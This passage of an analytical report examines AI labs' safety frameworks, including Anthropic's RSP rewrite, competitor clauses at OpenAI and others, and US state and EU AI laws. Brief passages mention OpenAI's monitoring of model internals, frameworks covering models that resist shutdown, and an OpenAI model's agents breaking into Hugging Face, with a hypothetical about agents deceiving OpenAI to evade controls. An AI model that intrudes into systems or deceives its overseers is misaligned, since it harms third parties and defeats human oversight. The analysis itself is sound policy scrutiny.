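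Habryka cited the example of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had insisted that the RSP made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that he had been right about the text, and that whether Anthropic might change it was a separate question. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them. Zvi Mowshowitz also saw the change as a breach of trust. Karnofsky answered that revising the RSP had taken a year of hard work, so it was wrong to say that Anthropic could change it at any time. Another critic said that people had chosen careers based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

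Hubinger is right that the policy never ruled out amendments. But people wanted to know what Anthropic would do when a pause became expensive, and a policy the company could rewrite was weak evidence about that. Habryka says he predicted what would happen. He recalls telling Anthropic employees that no company could keep out state hackers on the timescale they had in mind, and that Anthropic would change the ASL-4 security requirements before having to meet them. He says most of them dismissed this. He adds that some people outside the company supported racing against China because they assumed the labs could stop China from stealing their models.

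Hubinger also disagrees with Karnofsky's emphasis. He says he always made clear that the case for RSPs "heavily depends on them translating into regulation". By the time of the rewrite, he considered such regulation extremely unlikely, and he sees version 3.0 as a switch to a strategy based on transparency. Karnofsky can fairly reply that the RSP improved Anthropic's safeguards without help from the law, which is true of ASL-3 because the company could manage that level alone. For the higher levels, Hubinger's account is more convincing, because Anthropic had said that the safeguards might be impossible without help from governments.

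### Did the policy draw effort away from regulation?

More broadly, Habryka complains that RSPs diverted people who could have campaigned for direct regulation. He argues that around 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between asking governments to slow AI down immediately and asking companies and governments to promise to act once AI reached some future threshold. He estimates that about 60% of the field's talent and money went into the second approach, much of it through organisations such as METR that test models. He now considers these if-then commitments "dead", because nobody managed to define the thresholds or keep the promises. He would have preferred more work on measures such as legal liability for AI companies or limits on building data centres.

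Karnofsky disagreed, saying he sees even less political support for slowing AI down immediately than for rules based on testing. He counts recent laws in California and Europe as partial successes for the testing approach. He also denied that most people in AI safety had worked on either testing or RSPs. The head of METR objected that the organization had taken few experienced technical researchers from other safety work, though another commenter named more than a dozen of its staff who had long been involved in the field. Habryka later conceded that he had overstated some of his figures, and he estimated that the RSP had driven 15 to 20% of Anthropic's safety work.

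Nobody can observe what the same people would have achieved by lobbying for direct regulation. Karnofsky is right that more laws include testing and disclosure than limits on AI development, but legislators may have chosen disclosure partly because the companies and their supporters were asking for it. Habryka's argument is strongest on timing. If governments were most willing to act in 2023, a strategy of having them wait for a threshold missed the best opportunity, and the grey zone meant that the signal to act never came.

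*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more favourable to the rewrite. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also values the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, although they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. Its main worry is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

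Anthropic could have kept the old policy until a competitor forced it to use the escape clause. Some of Karnofsky's readers thought this would at least have alarmed the public. Karnofsky expected little concern, because the grey zone would have left Anthropic unable to show that the danger was real. He thought other labs would have learned that a company could abandon an RSP as soon as it became inconvenient without alarming anyone. His argument is plausible, but if he is right, the escape clause could never have worked as METR intended, because its main safeguard was a public declaration of danger.

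### A new forecast about competitors

In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced a hopeful forecast about governments with a pessimistic one about competitors. It wrote that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

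That phrase doesn't commit Anthropic to a high probability, because a company might sensibly prepare for something with a one-in-five chance. Karnofsky, by contrast, says plainly that he doesn't believe any leading company will pause or significantly slow its development on its own because of a policy like the RSP. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat but both would be better off if neither did. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

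Such a forecast could be self-fulfilling, because it gives other labs less reason to offer a pause. A reader asked Karnofsky whether Anthropic was signalling that it would be the first to defect. He replied that the company had only given itself more flexibility, and that he wouldn't want it to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

Anthropic repeated the forecast word for word in version 3.4 in July 2026. By the autumn, Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November he announced a pause in the general release of Anthropic's new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The RSP doesn't seem to have required the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he presents the company's unilateral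 steps as a way to start following legislation he would like to see. He still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The November pause is therefore only a partial test. It applies to general release, not to training, so Anthropic can keep up with its competitors while it lasts. It also doesn't refute Karnofsky's prediction, which was about development. In early December the pause was less than a week old, so it was too soon to tell how other labs would respond. The forecast will have come true if a competitor of similar ability uses a pause like this one to pull ahead with weaker safeguards. It will have failed if the other leading labs also hold back, or continue only with safeguards as strong as those Anthropic is waiting for.

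## Clauses about competitors in the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

Other labs besides Anthropic also planned for careless competitors. OpenAI added an escape clause about them to its safety framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Google DeepMind had already warned that its safeguards might depend on what the rest of the field did. Anthropic had also made a more hopeful forecast, that competitors would copy its framework, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments that they would each publish a framework by February 2025.

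### OpenAI's marginal risk clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model with Critical capability opens up a new route to such harm, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

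The competitor clause covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this would raise the risk to the whole world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that risk. For example, if a terrorist can get help from a competitor's model, a refusal from OpenAI's model achieves little. The clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements in that area once it has "rigorously" confirmed what happened. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and share information that backs this up.

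Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted the short version in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "we may adjust our requirements". The full conditions are stricter than that line suggests, but most of them rely on OpenAI's own judgment. OpenAI can test a competitor's released models, but the framework also covers unreleased ones, for which OpenAI would have to rely on the competitor's disclosures or on leaks.

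The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a competitor's release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add another 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI could reasonably call that a small increase. If ten labs reasoned the same way, they would together add about 3 points, three-quarters of what the competitor's release added.

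The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor is a stronger constraint. It prevents OpenAI from undercutting the careless lab, so the clause alone can't produce a spiral in which each developer lowers its safeguards below the last one's. But it does let the least careful developer set the minimum, and everyone else can lower their safeguards to just above it.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without invoking the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. One factor it considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments", which includes how other companies protect models that have crossed the thresholds. This is much the same reasoning as in the clause, but OpenAI doesn't have to announce that a competitor's conduct influenced the decision.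 OpenAI promises to publish the group's reasoning for major releases, though it may summarise or redact it.

### Astra and the rewritten rules

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause by December 2026. Using it secretly would have violated the framework, which requires public acknowledgement. OpenAI was making its requirements stricter that year. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have Critical cyber capabilities. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that it did. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

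OpenAI was not fully ready for this. In its 2025 framework, it had said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI still described changes to the framework as future work. It had paused much of its research until it could meet new security requirements, but continued some of Astra's training that already met them. Whether this was the promised halt depends on whether requirements that OpenAI was still putting in place count as "specified".

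OpenAI now runs detectors on a model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text), and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made monitoring compulsory because nobody had been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI had underestimated. A competitor that skips such monitoring can use the computing power for something else, and a competitor clause could relieve that disadvantage. OpenAI adopted the monitoring anyway, which is some evidence that having an escape clause doesn't make a lab eager to use it, although the danger in this case came from OpenAI's own model and not from a competitor's.

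OpenAI set out its new approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The fullest outside summary is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before public release. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence for safety falls short.

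Neither the August announcement nor the Japanese summary mentions the competitor clause, but that doesn't show that OpenAI has dropped it. The November document is about how OpenAI handles its own models, and the company was still using the Preparedness Framework to classify Astra in September. However, the clause may matter less than it did. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for California and European law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the "foundation" and included practices that go beyond the law. A competitor's carelessness doesn't normally excuse a company from a legal duty, so the clause is mainly relevant to those extra practices.

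By the end of November, OpenAI was proposing a different way to keep cautious labs from falling behind. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the labs to agree on capability limits and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen if a lab refused, whereas the 2025 clause set out what OpenAI might do in that case.

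### How other labs account for competitors

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. In the second version, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind described the safety of frontier AI as a global public good and wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless every relevant developer applies them. It recommended these safeguards to the whole industry, and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. A third version, published in September 2025, extended the framework to harmful manipulation and to models that might interfere with attempts to control them or shut them down.

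The argument is most persuasive for the theft of model weights. If three labs have equally dangerous models and only one can keep spies out, the spies will steal from one of the others. But the 2025 wording gives Google DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI has. Before OpenAI can depart from its framework, a competitor has to do something careless and OpenAI has to prove it. Google DeepMind's condition is that the field cooperates, which it has never fully done, so in a sense Google DeepMind has been free to depart from its framework since it wrote those words. Nothing in that passage requires it to announce that it is doing so.

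Other companies judge a model's danger partly by what competitors have released. Meta's February 2025 framework covers models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a competitor has already released a model that can do the same, Meta's model no longer meets that description. Microsoft, in a framework published the same month, considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. A competitor's release can therefore move either company's threshold without a separate escape clause.

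OpenAI avoided this problem in its biological and chemical category by comparing how much a model would help a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. Competitors' releases can't change that baseline, so a dangerous model stays classified as dangerous even when similar models are widely available. OpenAI may lower the safeguards, but it has to do so openly.

| Lab and framework | What a competitor's conduct can change | Conditions attached |
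|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards required for a dangerous model | Confirm the facts, judge the added risk, announce the change, stay safer than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it follows the framework's protocols | None in the passage itself |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as dangerous | None, because the comparison is part of the threshold |
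| Microsoft, February 2025 | How much danger a model is judged to add | None, because the comparison is part of the assessment |

Anthropic's Appendix A differs from all of these, because a competitor's good conduct can oblige Anthropic to do more.

### The Seoul deadline

A promise made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 offers an unusually clear test of the hope that AI companies would imitate one another's safety frameworks. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to explain at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. Four more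 companies, including Nvidia, signed later.

By around the time of the Paris summit, twelve of the twenty had published what METR counted as a framework. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had not. Several of the twelve, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in about the last ten days before the summit, which suggests that the deadline had an effect. xAI released only a draft, which it expected to apply to future models not yet in development.

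Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published the three best-known frameworks before the Seoul summit. OpenAI's (2025) progress report, published shortly before the Paris summit, cited the framework it had first published in December 2023. So the early imitation happened without a government deadline, as Anthropic had hoped, while most later adopters had first made a promise to governments.

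The labs' narrow forecast that competitors would publish frameworks was largely right. Only twelve of the twenty companies did so, but the twelve include most of the leading Western developers.

### What the labs copied

The frameworks have much in common. METR lists elements they tend to share, such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, and plans to make sure that tests bring out a model's full abilities. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes to its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

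OpenAI's use of Meta's ideas shows that labs can copy each other's reasons for doing less as well as for doing more. OpenAI's criteria require a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, such as AI-written political propaganda, because it didn't fit the criteria. OpenAI continued to address persuasion through its usage rules, and there are decent arguments for keeping a framework about catastrophes narrow.

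The best evidence on strictness comes from Stelling and colleagues, who graded twelve frameworks on how well they covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to about 35%. They calculated that a company combining the best existing practice from all twelve frameworks would score 52%. Companies could read one another's frameworks and copy whatever was better, so a race to the top should have brought the leading ones close to that figure, but even the best was well short of it.

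Almost none of the companies put a number on how much risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. Both were close to the core of what they had promised at Seoul. Most companies met the deadline with a document that left out the hardest part of what they had agreed to.

Grading companies on their documents can be unfair to one whose practice is better than its paperwork. OpenAI's response to Astra, for example, was stricter than anyone could have predicted from the vague Critical section of its framework. Grading can also be too generous, because a good document is little use if it covers the wrong stage of a model's lifecycle. In October 2026, the British AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers were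 now appearing during development. One example is the Hugging Face break-in, by a model that OpenAI never planned to release. The institute wants to help the industry develop shared practices, but it isn't trying to make them compulsory.

### The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023, five days after making voluntary commitments at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, which could have made the frameworks stricter and more alike. Its purposes were to advance safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and academics, and support useful applications of AI. The founders assumed that direct competitors would tell one another about dangers in their own products.

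The Forum has done some of this. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members and philanthropic donors created a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, a very small sum for companies of this size. The Forum has also published technical reports on how to write and apply safety frameworks. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI says it may use feedback from the Forum, among other bodies, when deciding which dangers to track.

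The information-sharing agreement is probably the most valuable of these for the competitor clauses, because it lets a lab check before concluding that a competitor has been careless. But it covers only members, who are less likely to be careless. The Forum also has no power to set a minimum standard or punish a company for falling below one. In 2026 OpenAI was still promising to work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards, "with or without government support". Three years after the Forum's creation, the labs evidently still had no standards they were all willing to follow.

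### Do the clauses predict a race or encourage one?

The most charitable interpretation of a competitor clause is that the lab is being honest about pressure it would face anyway. Labs may abandon promises that don't allow for this pressure. Anthropic's first policy had only a narrow exception for extreme emergencies, and the company ended up rewriting the policy. With a clause like OpenAI's, the public at least knows in advance what might happen, and the lab has to announce it if it does.

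A conditional promise can even discourage carelessness. Suppose that two labs decide each year whether to keep a costly safeguard. If both keep it, each gains 3 points a year. If only one drops it, that lab gains 4 and the other gains 1. If both drop it, each gains 2. A lab whose competitor will keep the safeguard whatever happens gains an extra point every year by dropping its own. But if the competitor will respond by dropping its safeguard the following year, the first lab gains 4 points that year and 2 in each year after. After three years it has 8 points, compared with the 9 it would have had if it had kept its safeguard.

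The real clauses are poor deterrents, though. The calculation works only if the competitor cares about the third year, and a lab that expects to build AGI before then may not. The careful lab must also notice the change quickly, but OpenAI has to confirm it rigorously and then stay safer than the competitor. Some competitors may not mind if everyone drops their safeguards. Holden Karnofsky seems to have such competitors in mind when he says that certain companies would treat a pause as an opportunity.

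Critics can argue that the clauses make a race more likely, because a lab that reads that a competitor's safeguards are negotiable has less reason to expect restraint from that competitor, and so less reason to show restraint itself. Google DeepMind's wording is more vulnerable to this objection than OpenAI's. If every lab makes its own safeguards depend on the rest of the field, it would be a stable outcome for all labs to adopt them or for none to, and in either case each lab could say that it had predicted the others correctly.

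There is little sign so far that these clauses have led any lab to relax its safeguards. OpenAI has apparently never used its clause, so it counts as untriggered and is not scored as a forecast. Labs were also competing hard long before they wrote these provisions, and would presumably continue if they deleted them. Provisions that apply without being invoked may do more immediate harm. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards under its clause, the public should hear about it. But if a Meta model falls below the company's threshold because a competitor has released something equally dangerous, Meta has followed its policy and has no exception to announce.

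## Forecasts about legislation in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

While the US federal government relied on voluntary measures, several states and the European Union passed laws that bind the labs. The labs had tried to shape these laws and had predicted their effects. Their predictions about California are the easiest to check, because on 21 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a letter about the same bill and reached different conclusions.

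### The dispute over SB 1047

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Under AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before training began, and an independent audit every year from 2026. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one.

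OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that dangers such as biological weapons were a matter for the federal government, and that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He quoted a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. Lofgren's letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, cited Meta's recent decision to withhold a model from the European Union. Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

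Anthropic's position changed over the summer. In July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill unless legislators rewrote it. The company wanted the state to require a safety protocol without dictating its contents, punish dishonesty about it, and hold developers partly liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Legislators accepted many of these changes but not all. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain (Anthropic, 2024). In theory he preferred federal rules, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

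Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

### What later events can test

OpenAI predicted that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead people to leave California if it became law, but the bill was vetoed, so the predictions were never tested. California has since passed a lighter law, SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. This is weak evidence against the prediction about departures, because companies that stayed under SB 53 might have left under SB 1047. OpenAI also didn't say how many people would leave or how much innovation would slow.

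OpenAI opposed a state safety law on the grounds that the federal government should act. It said it was encouraged by President Biden's executive order, and it endorsed three bills in Congress, including one to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Within five months, President Trump had revoked the order and all three bills had expired. OpenAI had not predicted that Congress would pass strict rules, and the bills it endorsed mostly concerned research and education. But its opposition to the state law was good safety policy only if the federal government acted, and by December 2026 Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models.

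Anthropic was right to doubt Congress. Amodei's letter also contained two forecasts about timing. He expected AI to become capable of serious misuse in perhaps as little as one to three years, and the cyber abilities of Anthropic's own models alarmed governments less than two years later. He thought detailed, prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and by June 2026 he was asking for some. The second forecast is less impressive, since Amodei was partly predicting his own opinion. Both forecasts were also hard to get wrong, because "as little as" allows for later dates.

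In its July letter, Anthropic attributed most of the opposition to provisions that had little to do with preventing catastrophe, and also predicted that a narrower bill would win wider support. SB 53 was such a bill, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto.

### Eighteen months to act

On 31 October 2024, a month after the veto, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months, which meant by the end of April 2026. Anthropic wanted laws that would require companies to publish safety policies like its Responsible Scaling Policy, publish risk tests for each new generation of models, and submit to some check that their statements were true. It also wanted incentives for companies to make the policies effective, because otherwise they "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". It favored simple, narrow rules and preferred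 a federal law, with state laws as a backstop.

This was advocacy, so a missed deadline would not have been a failed forecast. But Anthropic also warned that Congress might be too slow, and that delay could produce "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". Both warnings look accurate in hindsight. The unpublished export directive that forced two Anthropic models offline came six weeks after the deadline.

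California met part of the request four months before the deadline. SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report serious dangers.

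Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework or lying about it, so its voluntary promises become legally binding. But the company still decides what to promise, and it may weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which is the kind of change SB 53 allows. The law may encourage vagueness, since a lab that makes a precise promise is easier to fine than one that says it "may consider" a safeguard.

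Legislators had considered a stronger version. In July 2025 the bill still required independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A later Assembly analysis lists the final changes, which cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in would therefore probably have been reportable under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

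New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to revise it. She had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original article (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according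 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect in January 2027.

| What Anthropic asked for in October 2024 | What existed by the end of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published safety policies | Compulsory in California; law passed in New York |
| Published risk tests for new models | Summaries compulsory in California; law passed in New York |
| A way to verify companies' statements | Fines for false statements and protection for whistleblowers, but no audits |
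| Incentives to make policies effective | Fines for breaking a policy, but no minimum standard for its contents |
| A federal law, or state laws as a backstop | State laws only |

The states therefore passed most of the transparency requirements on time, but much less of what Anthropic had said those requirements would need to work. They also left out the shared liability that Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047.

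### Illinois and the independent audit

Illinois adopted a stronger check two months after the deadline, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Most of the act follows California's law, but from January 2028 it also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

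| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No, removed by amendment | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
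| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

The Illinois audit covers less than SB 1047's would have. An auditor under SB 1047 would have checked whether a developer had taken reasonable care to prevent critical harm, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's disclosure rules and its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the law, said that a company could pass and still have "a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). TechNet, an industry group, instead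 objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards to guide them. Both are partly right, and a standard for what a framework must contain would help with both problems.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Anthropic thereby accepted a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It had tried to extend the same deadline in SB 1047 to 15 days, because it thought a shorter one would distract people dealing with an emergency. OpenAI had moved further, having once argued that states should leave frontier safety to the federal government. Less than two years later, in April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told an Illinois senate committee that although the federal government was still well placed to lead, Illinois, California and New York could together "create a de facto national direction of travel".

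OpenAI's 2024 letter warned of a patchwork of state laws, and lawyers disagree about whether one has appeared. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. The laws differ in ways that are fairly easy to manage, because a company that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor will satisfy the strictest version of each rule. They have turned out to be closer to a common standard than to the patchwork OpenAI warned of, partly because New York rewrote its law to match California's.

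### Attempts to override the states

In 2025, labs had some reason to expect Congress to replace state laws. OpenAI asked the White House in March to relieve companies of state AI rules, and in May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium as too blunt. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The vote showed how hard it was to get rid of state laws without offering a federal law in return. It doesn't show that 99 senators supported rules for frontier models, because they had many reasons to remove the moratorium, including state laws on child safety and deepfakes.

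President Trump tried again with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration judged too burdensome. He also asked for a proposal that Congress could pass to override state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so its success depended on courts striking the laws down, Congress overriding them, or states backing off to keep their funding.

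New York and Illinois went on to regulate frontier labs despite the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act barely a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Illinois's House then passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling. The order may still have discouraged stricter bills, although Hochul gave a different reason for narrowing the RAISE Act. In December 2026 the California law was still in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect within weeks.

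Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, the California and Illinois laws specify what kind of federal rule could replace their own requirements. California may let a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois allows something similar for its whole law, but only if the federal rule also requires equivalent independent audits. A weak federal rule would therefore not release companies from their state duties unless Congress expressly overrode the states.

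### The European Union's AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI continued to operate in the EU after the Act came into force in August 2024.

Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the European Union have had to document how the models work and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a tenth of the American threshold), must also test for serious risks, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher,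 and can order it to withdraw a model. A lab with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still has to obey the Act.

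Warnings that companies would withhold products held up better than Altman's threat to leave. In July 2024, in a case Lofgren cited, Meta decided not to release in the EU a model that could handle both images and text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. But Meta's main dispute was with privacy regulators over training on Europeans' data, so the case is poor evidence about safety rules.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It did not propose delaying the safety duties for the most powerful models. A lab that had expected the whole Act to be delayed would have been wrong about those duties, which mattered most to it.

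### Was transparency all that was possible?

In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, going much further than any state had in law. Axios wrote in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

Amodei gives two reasons for having asked for less before. One is the danger of writing detailed rules too early. He says Anthropic saw this with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort. The other reason is political. He writes that transparency laws and measures such as export controls on chips were not enough, but "have felt like all that was possible".

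The political explanation is a forecast about what politicians would accept, and the record only partly supports it. In 2024 California's legislature passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and in 2025 New York's did too. The governors stopped both, so Amodei is right that neither survived. But politicians were also listening to the labs. OpenAI asked California to reject SB 1047, and Anthropic worked to reduce the state's power to act before harm occurred. In August 2024 Amodei still listed the attorney general's ability to seek a court order before any harm as a "vector for overreach", but twenty-two months later he wanted the government to be able to block a release before any harm.

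Amodei can reasonably say that the evidence changed between his 2024 letter and the new proposal, and the letter had said that stricter rules might become appropriate. The new proposal also limits the blocking power to four kinds of risk and includes protection against political favouritism. Even so, a lab that supports only the rules it thinks can pass influences which rules can pass, so its forecast is partly self-fulfilling. Amodei seems to acknowledge some of the drawbacks of waiting, because he worries that governments' first steps in 2026 were at least a year behind the technology.

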